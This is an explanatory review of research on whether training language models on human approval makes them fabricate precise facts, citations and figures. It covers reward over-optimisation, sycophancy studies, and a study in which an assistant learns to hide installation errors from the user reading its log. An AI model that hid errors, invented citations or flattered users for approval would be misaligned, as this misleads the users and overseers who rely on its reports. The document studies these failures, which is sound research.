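# Does training language models for human approval make them invent specific facts?

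## What the question asks and how models are trained and scored

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text from an enormous body of writing. Developers then train them to answer questions helpfully, relying largely on people's judgements of the answers. People can usually tell whether an answer reads well, but they often lack the time and knowledge to check whether it is true. Researchers have therefore asked whether training on human approval encourages models to invent specific facts.

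Suppose a user asks whether coffee improves running performance. A model could answer that caffeine gives most people a small boost over long distances, though the boost varies a good deal from person to person. That answer is true but a little dull. The model could instead say that caffeine cuts 10-kilometre times by 6.8%, according to a 2014 trial by Harlow and Petersen with 212 club runners. The trial and all its details are made up for this example. *Fabricated specificity* is a precise, checkable item (a date, figure, name, quotation or citation) stated as fact without support. Such items are often false, though a made-up figure can be right by luck.

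A reader with time and a library would find out that the trial doesn't exist, but one who can't check sees only a vague answer and an answer with a number and a source. In human writing, those details are fairly good signs that the writer looked the matter up, so preferring the second answer is reasonable. But a language model can produce the same details without the effort of looking anything up. How strongly real raters prefer such answers has to be measured.

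### From human judgements to a trained model

The standard method of training language models for human approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the three-stage recipe that OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022.

Developers start by fine-tuning the model on examples of questions with good answers, so that it answers a question instead of continuing the text. The result is a *policy*, which assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. If the model is asked the coffee question twenty times, it may give twenty different answers, a few of which include an invented trial.

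Next, people compare answers. They see two or more replies to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers use a large collection of these choices to train a *reward model*, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. The usual version assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

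Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being chosen, a one-point lead about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as likely as possible. Adding ten points to every score would not change these probabilities, so a high score means only that people would probably pick this answer over the alternatives. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is often incorrect. It was only better than the other answers in the comparison, and sometimes all of them were wrong. If raters pick the Harlow and Petersen answer often enough, the reward model may come to give confident citations high scores, even on subjects that no rater looked at.

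In the last stage, the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly this training pushes the policy away from the answers it would have given before. Developers usually limit this pressure because the reward at best approximates what they want, and the policy's scores can keep rising while its answers get worse.

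A simpler way to apply a reward model is *best-of-N* selection: draw N answers to the same prompt, score them all, and keep the highest. This can change what users read without changing the model. If one answer in ten cites an invented trial, a batch of twelve will contain at least one such answer about 72% of the time. A reward model that reliably scores such answers highest would then select one from most batches. Developers can also fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring answers, a procedure called rejection sampling. Lambert gives 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt as typical for this.

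### Liking, being moved and being agreed with

People speak loosely of training models "to get humans to agree", and the phrase covers signals that can pull in opposite directions.

An *approval reward* measures how much a rater or user likes or accepts an answer. The pairwise choices above and thumbs-up ratings both measure approval. A *persuasion reward* measures how far an answer moves a listener's belief towards a chosen position. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had UK adults rate their agreement with political statements before and after talking to a model. They measured the persuasive effect as the difference in average final opinion between these people and a control group who had no such conversation. They also trained a reward model to predict belief change at each turn. In some conditions, the system generated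 at least 12 candidate replies per turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect, which is best-of-N with a persuasion reward instead of an approval reward.

*Sycophancy* is a separate behaviour, in which the model endorses the user's stated or implied view even when it is wrong. A persuasion reward gives no credit for this, because repeating a listener's opinion doesn't change it. If a user is convinced that coffee does nothing for runners, the sycophantic reply agrees with him. A reply trained to persuade him of coffee's benefits has to contradict him and may annoy him. Approval might favour either reply, depending on his temperament, and either could cite an invented trial. Sycophancy can also enter through the way developers collect their data. Lambert mentions a question inspired by the researcher John Schulman, whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers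 to it.

A *correctness reward* checks the answer against the truth or against a source. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three quantities that are often conflated in discussions of RLHF: whether an answer is correct, whether a human judge under time pressure accepts it, and what score it gets from the automatic reward used in training. Their judges had three minutes for a question about a long passage and ten minutes for a computer program. In a pilot study, judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests before judging a program, so Wen and colleagues used a training reward for programs that passed the two simplest tests available. The judges' verdicts correlated more strongly with this crude reward (0.59) than with actual correctness (0.49).

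Commercial systems can use both kinds of signal at once. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists preference rates and measured correctness among the signals that train the router, the component that chooses which of the company's models handles each request. Combining signals makes it hard to tell from a finished product which one produced a given behavior, which is one reason controlled experiments are better evidence on this question than anecdotes about chatbots.

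### Counting what an answer gets wrong

A long answer is rarely entirely true or entirely false. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences in short biographies mixed supported and unsupported information. Its method breaks an answer into "atomic facts", short statements that each carry one piece of information, and checks each one against Wikipedia. The score is the share that Wikipedia supports. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extended the idea beyond biographies. It extracts only claims that evidence could in principle settle, which excludes advice, opinions and fiction. It then uses each claim as a Google search query and has a language model judge whether the results support it.

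This kind of work produces two measures. *Accuracy per claim* is the share of an answer's fact-checkable claims that are true, and *false claims per answer* is the number that are false. One can improve without the other improving, as three hypothetical answers show.

| Answer | Claims | False claims | Accuracy per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and cautious | 5 | 1 | 80% |
| Long and fairly careful | 20 | 3 | 85% |
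| Long and padded with inventions | 20 | 8 | 60% |

The careful long answer is more accurate than the short one but contains three times as many falsehoods, because it has a higher *information density*, the number of fact-checkable claims in a message or conversation. Only the padded answer is worse on both measures. Accuracy per claim matters more to someone who takes away a single fact, while the number of falsehoods matters more to someone who pastes the whole answer into a memo, since every false claim is copied with it.

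The same divergence appears in real systems. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares two older OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4o. o3 was very slightly more accurate per claim, with 12.7% of its claims incorrect against 12.9% for GPT-4o. But its answers contained more correct claims (7.7 against 6.8), and 22.0% of them contained at least one major incorrect claim, against 20.6% for GPT-4o. Those figures imply roughly 1.1 false claims per answer for o3 and 1.0 for GPT-4o. The newsletter writer karozieminski reports a starker case from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), in which individual claims were right about 23% more often than the previous model's, but the chance of any mistake in an answer fell by only 3% because the answers contained more facts.

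An answer can contain more facts without being less accurate. In the biographies that Min and colleagues checked, PerplexityAI, which could search the web, gave 40.8 facts per answer and scored 71.5%, while InstructGPT, which could not, gave 26.3 and scored 42.5%. However, a model can raise its score by writing fewer facts or declining to answer, so *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports the number of supported claims as well as the share of claims that are supported.

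These numbers are somewhat unreliable, more so for deciding which claims are false than for counting claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a model's counts correlated with those of professional fact-checkers at 0.87. But when Song and colleagues had human annotators check 320 claims against search results, the results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted only 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the rest. The automatic score counts both the inconclusive and the contradicted claims as "unsupported". Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) later audited the same tool by hand in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* Where their two annotators agreed, the tool was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Two runs on the same answer gave identical lists of claims less than half the time, and switching the evidence from web search to the subject's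 Wikipedia article lowered measured accuracy in long biographies by about twenty points. Comparing two models under the same checking procedure is therefore much more informative than looking at either score alone.

### Mistakes, lies and indifference

Counting false claims does not show why a model makes them. *Hallucination* is a plausible false or unsupported statement that the model does not recognise as such. *Deception* is asserting something that the model's other answers indicate it does not believe. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a test of this distinction in *The MASK Benchmark*. They put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to misstate a fact, then ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms (with two further indirect questions if the answer is yes or no). If the neutral answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief; otherwise the model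 is treated as having no belief about the fact. A statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief. If the model repeats a mistaken belief, it counts as inaccurate but honest. The scenarios supply an intention to mislead, and the test does not check for one.

Applying the same procedure to the coffee answer would mean asking the model later, neutrally, whether Harlow and Petersen ran such a trial. A consistent yes points to hallucination and a consistent no to deception, but for a detail this obscure the model might well give neither. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe something close to this, using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's category of speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. They estimate how probable the model takes a statement to be, record whether it asserts the statement, and compute one minus the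 absolute correlation between the two. This index is near one when a model's claims bear little relation to its beliefs. It is near zero for an honest but misinformed model and also for a systematic liar, because the claims of both depend on what they believe.

Papers use "deception" differently, which matters when comparing their headline claims. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) uses the term broadly, to include factual hallucinations and fabricated citations. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) treats hallucination separately and defines deception by its function, as a misrepresentation that can bring about some behaviour in the recipient, typically to the deceiver's benefit. The coding rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) exclude ordinary factual errors and merely confident wording, and treat a contradiction alone as insufficient evidence. The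 narrower usage seems better here, because a rater looking at the Harlow and Petersen answer sees the same words whatever caused the model to produce them. An approval reward could therefore increase invented detail without the model "deciding" to deceive anyone.

### What would count as evidence

The hypothesis is causal, so the most useful comparison is between the same model before and after training on approval, answering the same prompts. Wen and colleagues predicted that if RLHF made models misleading, human approval would rise out of proportion to correctness and judges would accept wrong answers more often. That pattern would support part of the hypothesis, but a wrong answer can also persuade people through its tone or selective quotation. To show that training makes models invent specific facts, researchers have to count the invented details and find more of them after training,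 preferably with the number rising as optimisation pressure increases. It would also help to show that raters who cannot check the answers prefer those with false detail to plainer true ones, since without that preference the reward model would not learn to favour false detail.

A fall in the share of claims that are true would be stronger evidence that training for approval makes models invent facts than a rise in false claims per answer, because longer answers can contain more false claims even when that share stays the same. The rise would still matter to readers, but it would suggest that models were making more claims per answer rather than becoming more likely to fabricate each one.

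The hypothesis would be weaker if raters marked down unsupported detail, or if training on approval left accuracy per claim unchanged or improved it. It would also be weaker if the same amount of training on a correctness reward produced just as many inventions, because approval would then not be the cause. If models with no approval training also fabricated facts, there would have to be another cause, though approval could still add to it. Much also depends on who the raters are and the conditions they work under. An experiment whose raters have a search engine and half an hour per answer could find no effect, but that wouldn't show what happens when raters have three minutes.

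## How selection for approval changes what a model says

If raters prefer answers with precise details and can't tell which details are invented, a short calculation predicts most of the effect of training on their choices. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) does this calculation for sycophancy towards users who hold false beliefs. Its central result holds for any behaviour that can be scored numerically, so it should also apply to inventing specific facts. This is an inference, since the paper neither discusses nor measures invented facts.

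### Reweighting the starting model

The usual training objective adds up the reward and subtracts a charge for moving away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; E_{\pi}[r(y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $r(y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$, and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities are from the old ones, and is zero when the two are identical. The number $\beta$ sets the optimisation pressure, because a larger $\beta$ makes it cheaper to move away. For any one prompt, the policy that solves this problem exactly is

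$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the starting model's answers and makes the probabilities add up to one. In this idealised picture, training never creates a new answer. It only changes how often the model gives the answers it might have given anyway. At $\beta = 1$, if one answer scores a point more than another, training multiplies its relative probability by $e$, about 2.7.

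Now let $g(y)$ be any measure of behaviour, for instance 1 if the answer contains an invented citation and 0 if it doesn't. Its average after training is the starting model's average of $g\,e^{\beta r}$, divided by $Z$. Subtracting the average of $g$ before training gives Theorem 1 of the paper:

$$E_{\pi_\beta}[g] - E_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

A behaviour becomes more common exactly when it covaries positively with the weight $e^{\beta r}$ among the starting model's own answers. Invented citations will therefore become more common if they tend to appear in answers that score well, even if raters don't want them or notice them.

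When $\beta$ is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, and the change is roughly $\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(g, r)$. The behaviour then grows if it goes with higher reward on average. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the exact result is also simple. If a share $p$ of the starting model's answers show it, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of answers with and without it, then

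$$\text{change in share} = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the model shows the behavior half the time and zero when it always or never does. Shapira and colleagues point out that selection therefore has almost no effect on a model that is confident in its answer whatever the user believes.

Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than $y$. An answer is selected if it outscores the other $N-1$ draws, which happens with probability $U^{N-1}$, and the behaviour changes by $N\,\mathrm{Cov}(g, U^{N-1})$. With 16 draws, an answer at the 99th percentile of reward becomes almost 14 times more likely, while a median answer becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Only the ranking matters, so a slight preference for detail has the same effect as a strong one if the reward model applies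 it consistently.

### A worked example

Suppose the starting model answers a hard factual question with a hedge 50% of the time, a correct specific answer 20% of the time and a wrong specific answer 30% of the time. The raters can't check the answers, and the reward model learns to give 0 to a hedge and 1 to any specific answer, right or wrong. A one-point gap is a clear but not extreme preference.

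At $\beta = 1$, the hedge keeps a weight of 1 and both kinds of specific answer get a weight of 2.72. Multiplying these weights by the starting shares gives 0.50, 0.54 and 0.82. Dividing each by their total, 1.86, gives the second row below. The other rows add some checking.

| Case | Hedged | Correct and specific | Wrong and specific | Accuracy among specific answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
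| Raters check nothing | 27% | 29% | 44% | 40% |
| Raters catch half the errors, unpredictably | 41% | 44% | 15% | 75% |
| Raters always catch the same half of the errors | 34% | 37% | 29% | 56% |

If no one checks the answers, accuracy among specific answers stays at 40%, because right and wrong ones get the same weight. But wrong answers rise from 30% to 44% of all responses. Best-of-N selection has a similar effect if ties are broken at random. Keeping the better of two draws produces 45% wrong answers, and keeping the best of four produces 56%.

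In the third row, raters catch half of the wrong answers and score them −2. If the reward model can't predict which errors they will catch, it gives every wrong answer the average score of −0.5, and wrong answers fall to 15%. At this penalty, raters would need to catch only about one error in five to stop wrong answers from becoming more common.

This is rather optimistic, because some errors are easier to catch than others. Suppose raters always notice half of the errors (absurd dates, say) and never notice the other half (a plausible trial with 212 runners). The average reward for a wrong answer is still −0.5, but the formula averages the weights $e^{\beta r}$, not the rewards, and the unnoticed errors keep their full weight of 2.72. Wrong answers fall only slightly, to 29%. Nearly all of them are now unnoticed errors, which have risen from 15% of answers to 28%.

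The rise in false answers also depends on how often the model's specific answers were right before training. If it had given correct specific answers 45% of the time and wrong ones 5% of the time, the same unchecked reward would have raised correct answers to 66% and wrong ones only to 7%. Training would mostly have added correct facts that the model had previously left out, which is a good reason for developers to reward detail. Rewarding detail becomes a problem when raters check little of it and the model's specific answers are often wrong.

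### When accuracy per claim falls

In the example, the model makes more false claims, but the share of its claims that are false does not rise. That share would rise only if something affected true and false details differently.

The most likely explanation is that a model hedges more on questions it knows less about, so a reward for detail adds specific claims mostly where the model is least accurate. In a hypothetical case with two equally common kinds of question, the model hedges on 10% of easy questions and 90% of hard ones. Its specific answers are right 90% of the time on easy questions and 30% of the time on hard ones, so 84% are right overall. Applying the same reward for detail at $\beta = 1$ lowers the overall figure to 78%, although the accuracy of specific answers on each kind of question stays the same. The overall figure falls because most of the hedges that become specific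 claims are on hard questions.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, found the same pattern within single answers. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and checked each claim against Wikipedia and then Google. The share of claims that were accurate fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. If the number of claims is proportional to the number of words, the 500-word biography contains more than eight times as many false claims as the 100-word one.

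Zhao and colleagues then tested why longer responses were less accurate. When they altered facts in a biography's opening sentence to make it less accurate, the sentences after it were as accurate as before, so early mistakes were not causing later ones. The amount of preceding text also made little difference. A 200-word passage on someone's career was about 92.5% accurate whether it followed 100 words or 400. The amount the model had to write about one topic mattered more. Accuracy was 2 to 3 points higher when it split 400 words between two topics than when it wrote all 400 about one. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model uses its most reliable facts first and then turns to less reliable ones. They set the length by instruction, with no approval training involved, and the loss of accuracy was modest. Still, a reward for information density would also push a model towards less reliable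 facts.

Accuracy would also fall if raters preferred false details to true ones. This is quite possible, because an invented statistic can be rounder, more striking or more relevant than the one a study actually found.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

The worked example assumes that raters overvalue wrong answers. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) gives a more general account of how this happens. In its model, an AI system acts in an environment that the evaluator sees only in part. The evaluator forms a belief about the rest and judges the system by how good the outcome probably was. With unlimited comparisons, ordinary RLHF then learns how good an outcome looks to the evaluator, and trains the policy to make outcomes look good.

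Lang and colleagues use the term *deceptive inflation* for a policy that looks better than the truly best policy and that the evaluator overestimates by more on average. The definition doesn't depend on what the system believes, so an honest hallucination could qualify. They use *overjustification* for a policy that performs worse than the best one but that the evaluator underestimates by less on average. Their main theorem covers cases where the best-looking policy looks better than the truly best one but performs worse. If what the evaluator sees is fully determined by what happened, the best-looking policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Its apparent value is higher than the best policy's and its real value is lower, so its apparent value minus its real value must be greater. That requires more overestimation, less underestimation or both.

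In their example, an assistant installs software while the user reads a log. The assistant can send error messages where nobody will see them. If the log has no message about a component, the user doesn't know whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failure. A user who thinks hiding is unlikely will prefer a log with no error message, so the assistant learns to hide its errors. In small simulations with an artificial evaluator, the assistant's behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted. In a second version of the task, too much suspicion led the assistant to print long logs that the user didn't want, just to prove that it had done the work.

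A rater who reads about Harlow and Petersen's trial is in a similar position because he sees the citation but not whether the trial exists. If he assumes most citations are real, he will rate an invented one too highly. If he distrusts any claim without a reference, the model may pad its answers with real but unnecessary references. The comparison is imperfect because Lang and colleagues explicitly exclude systems that describe outcomes to the evaluator in their own words, as a chatbot does. This seems to make the problem worse, since the chatbot writes the evidence the rater relies on.

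They also tried giving the learning algorithm a correct description of the evaluator's beliefs. In three of four small tests, this produced the best policy where ordinary RLHF had failed. In the fourth, the assistant kept hiding errors because the feedback didn't contain enough information to show that the user minded.

### Goodhart's law and over-optimisation

All of this is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect for language models. Human labels are expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for the human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised a policy against those, and tracked what the gold model made of the results. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the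 score from the smaller model kept going up. For best-of-N they could fit it with

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta' d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and $\alpha$ and $\beta'$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta'$, and optimising past that point loses ground. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve with the same rise and fall. Charging the policy for KL divergence did not help it reach a higher gold score at a given distance, and worked much like stopping the training early.

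Random error in the reward model doesn't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the reward is the true value plus well-behaved independent noise, selection partly favours noise, but the true value still rises. A fall requires worse errors, such as answers that the reward model badly overrates. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that optimisation stays useful while extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors in the measure. As extreme errors become relatively more common, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful.

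*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example of a model that produces two ordinary answers 49% of the time each and a third answer 2% of the time. The third answer is the least acceptable but gets the highest reward because of an irrelevant feature. Over the starting model's answers, the reward still correlates positively with acceptability, so a developer who tested the reward on typical outputs would find nothing wrong. Strong optimisation nevertheless moves probability onto the bad answer. The factor $p(1-p)$ therefore offers only limited reassurance. Light pressure hardly changes a behaviour that appears in 2% of answers, but a large enough batch of draws will almost always contain it.

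More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the improvement from training that grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Once $K$ passes $\log M$, further optimisation brings no benefit and risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes. They tested the dependence on data with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and the predicted curve fitted closely for both best-of-N and the exponential reweighting described above. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds over-optimisation in RLHF, in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, and in selection among finished answers.

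These results are limited as evidence about invented facts because the "true" reward in both sets of experiments was itself a model of human preference. The experiments measure how far a policy drifts from what raters like, and if raters like invented detail, the gold model may also score it highly. In the worked example, the reward model predicts the raters perfectly, and false answers still increase. More comparisons from the same raters would correct a reward model that mispredicts their preferences, but would not help if the raters can't tell a real trial from a made-up one.

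### Reward gaps in real reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how often actual reward models favour sycophantic answers. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply with "Are you sure?". For each question, they generated 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them all with three public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

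On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, agreeing answers had a higher average reward than corrections. The rate was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no better. On most prompts the reward favoured the correction, so optimisation should have made the model less sycophantic there. In a best-of-N test with a different language model, sycophancy rose with $N$ on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, as expected. That model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before.

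Some of the gap in these figures could reflect a preference for tone. The researchers got the two sets of answers by giving the model different instructions, one to support the user and one to put accuracy first, so the agreeing answers may also have been warmer or more assertive. The paper doesn't control for length or sentiment. A similar study of invented detail would have the same problem, since a specific answer usually sounds more confident than a hedged one.

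Shapira and colleagues attribute the gap to the raters. If the raters' choices fit the standard pairwise model and there are unlimited comparisons, the average gap equals the average log-odds that raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one. Raters can favour the agreeing answer in most comparisons without making this average positive, because a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many slight preferences for agreement. By the same reasoning, raters who usually like precise figures but strongly reject the fabrications they discover could produce a reward that disfavours detail on average.

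The theory assumes unlimited data and a policy that reaches the exact optimum, and real training has neither. It also treats each prompt separately, but a neural network generalises across prompts, so a model rewarded for detail on subjects it knows may become more specific about subjects it doesn't. Finally, the theory holds the reward fixed, although developers can collect new comparisons on the trained model's answers, and raters may have grown more suspicious by then.

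Even within the theory, the direction of change can depend on how strong the optimisation is. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the remaining 1% score 5. At $\beta = 1$ the average weights are 2.7 for agreement and 2.5 for correction, so agreement becomes more common. At $\beta = 2$ they are 7.4 and 221, so correction becomes more common, because of the few corrections that score 5. A test under light optimisation may therefore give the wrong answer about heavy optimisation.

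### The penalty, and what it has to detect

Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy. Let $A(y)$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 otherwise. They subtract $\lambda A(y)$ from the reward on prompts that contain such a belief, with

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are again the average weights of answers with and without the behaviour. This guarantees that the trained policy, at the optimum, agrees with false beliefs no more often than the starting model did. Among all policies that meet this condition, it is also the closest in KL divergence to what ordinary training would have produced, so it gives up as little as possible of whatever else the raters taught. It does not make the model less sycophantic than it was to begin with, except where the reward already did so. Since a separate $\lambda$ for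 every prompt would be impractical, the paper also describes a single penalty that holds the average rate steady.

The authors cite a test of a similar penalty in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024), but did not test their own. Papadatos and Freedman trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a reward model's internal activations, to recognise sycophantic answers, and subtracted its score from the reward. They then asked for feedback on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. Selecting the best of up to 32 answers with the ordinary reward made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion, while selecting with the penalised reward made it depend less. They caution that such probes can be brittle.

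If the penalty in the worked example applies to every specific answer, the formula gives $\lambda = 1$, which cancels the reward for detail and returns the model to 50% hedges, 20% correct answers and 30% wrong ones. This keeps false answers down but also loses the gain in correct ones. Applying the penalty only to wrong answers works much better. In that case $\lambda$ is about 0.6, wrong answers stay at 30%, and correct ones rise to 36%. But this version needs a detector that can identify wrong answers, and anyone who had one could use it directly as a correctness reward.

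Agreement is easier to detect than invented facts, because the user's opinion and the model's reply both appear in the conversation. But Shapira and colleagues warn that any practical detector will be noisy and that training against it may exploit its errors. An invented citation can look exactly like a real one, so a detector that checks only wording will either penalise real citations too or miss the most realistic inventions, which training will then favour.

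## What human raters prefer in an answer

The worked example assumed that every specific answer, right or wrong, scores one point higher than a hedge. False answers increase only if a similar lead exists in practice, because training makes a behaviour more common when it goes with higher scores. An ideal experiment would ask people whether they prefer an invented statistic or a plainer true statement. The closest studies vary something slightly different, such as an answer's tone, its length or the number of sources it cites.

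### Assertive answers and the errors raters miss

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports an early test with 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group of crowdworkers rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they liked. Another group checked the texts for ten types of error, such as refusing a reasonable request, going off topic or getting a fact wrong. The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the rating. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors also lowered it, but by much less.

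Raters also found factual errors hard to judge. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between raters was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors. As an attention check, the researchers included some answers to the wrong question. Raters marked these as less factual, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false and the instructions told them to judge facts in absolute terms. They had probably formed a general impression of each answer and let it influence their other judgements.

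The researchers then varied the tone by giving the models hidden instructions to write either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if they knew the topic very well, or cautiously, as if they didn't know it. Crowdworkers judged 1,500 of the resulting texts, and the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true rates.

Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more of them in assertive answers. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers counted fewer, probably because cautious answers were shorter and claimed less. This comparison leaves out refusals, which the cautious instruction raised from 3.5% to 24%. A reward model fitted to the crowdworkers' judgements would learn to give lower scores to the more accurate style.

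Ratings of overall quality correlated with assertiveness at 0.68. That doesn't show that people reward an assertive tone, because the instruction to be cautious also made some answers worse, which would lower their ratings whatever their tone. When a user asked for a sloe gin recipe, one cautious model replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead.

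Assertiveness is also different from specificity. "Caffeine definitely makes you faster" is assertive but contains no figure, and a tentative sentence could still cite the Harlow and Petersen trial. A model told to sound very knowledgeable may well add names and numbers, but Hosking and colleagues didn't count them. Their experiment does show that raters without expertise are poor at catching false statements, and worse when the writing is confident.

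### Convincing falsehoods against true corrections

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset in which crowdworkers for Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had picked the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. The researchers then fitted the standard pairwise model, replacing the gap between the two scores with a weighted sum of these comparisons, $\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$, where $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are level. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much raters care about the feature. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

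Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. Being truthful also helped. But no single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points, and a move from 50% to 56% corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.24. If raters valued detail only that much, training at $\beta = 1$ in the worked example would raise wrong specific answers from 30% to 34%, instead of 44%. Four times the optimisation pressure would raise them to about 43%, so a weak preference can still add many wrong specific answers if training is heavier.

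In a more direct test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and imagined a user stating each one and asking for a comment. They compared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a reply that argued convincingly that the user was right. They generated 4,096 versions of the false reply and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

The reward model behind Claude 2 rated the well-supported false reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually rated the explained correction above the false reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it rated the false reply higher 45% of the time. Both corrections were true and contradicted the user, so the explanation largely accounts for the difference. A model that doesn't know the details of a subject can only give the bare correction or make something up.

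The human raters had no internet access and saw only the explained corrections and the false replies. They usually chose the correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder. The raters were not the imagined users and had no stake in the misconceptions, so flattery can't explain their mistakes. The paper is about sycophancy, but this part measures how well people resist a persuasive falsehood when they can't look anything up.

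Later work has weakened the broader claim that raters like agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how often raters preferred the more agreeable of two answers, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in three datasets, including the Anthropic one.

| Dataset | Raters | All comparisons | User's factual claim was valid | User's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid |
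|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness data | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The figures are percentage points. In all three datasets, the two answers most often agreed with the user equally. Raters often favoured agreement most when the user was right, which is reasonable. Visitors to Chatbot Arena are the worrying exception, since they strongly preferred answers that endorsed invalid moral or interpersonal claims. Sycophancy in preference data depends a good deal on who is rating and what they are asked to do.

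Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a dataset full of valid claims can reward agreement because the claims are right, yet still teach a model that agreement is rewarded in general. Similarly, a model could learn that detail is rewarded in general if most of the figures that raters see are true.

### Why people believe detail

Long before language models existed, psychologists had found that detail makes statements more believable. In a 1983 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate with a strong interest in social justice. They asked students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but the extra detail makes the description sound more like Linda.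 Researchers have replicated this mistake, called the conjunction fallacy, many times. It becomes much less common when they ask how many women out of a hundred would fit each description.

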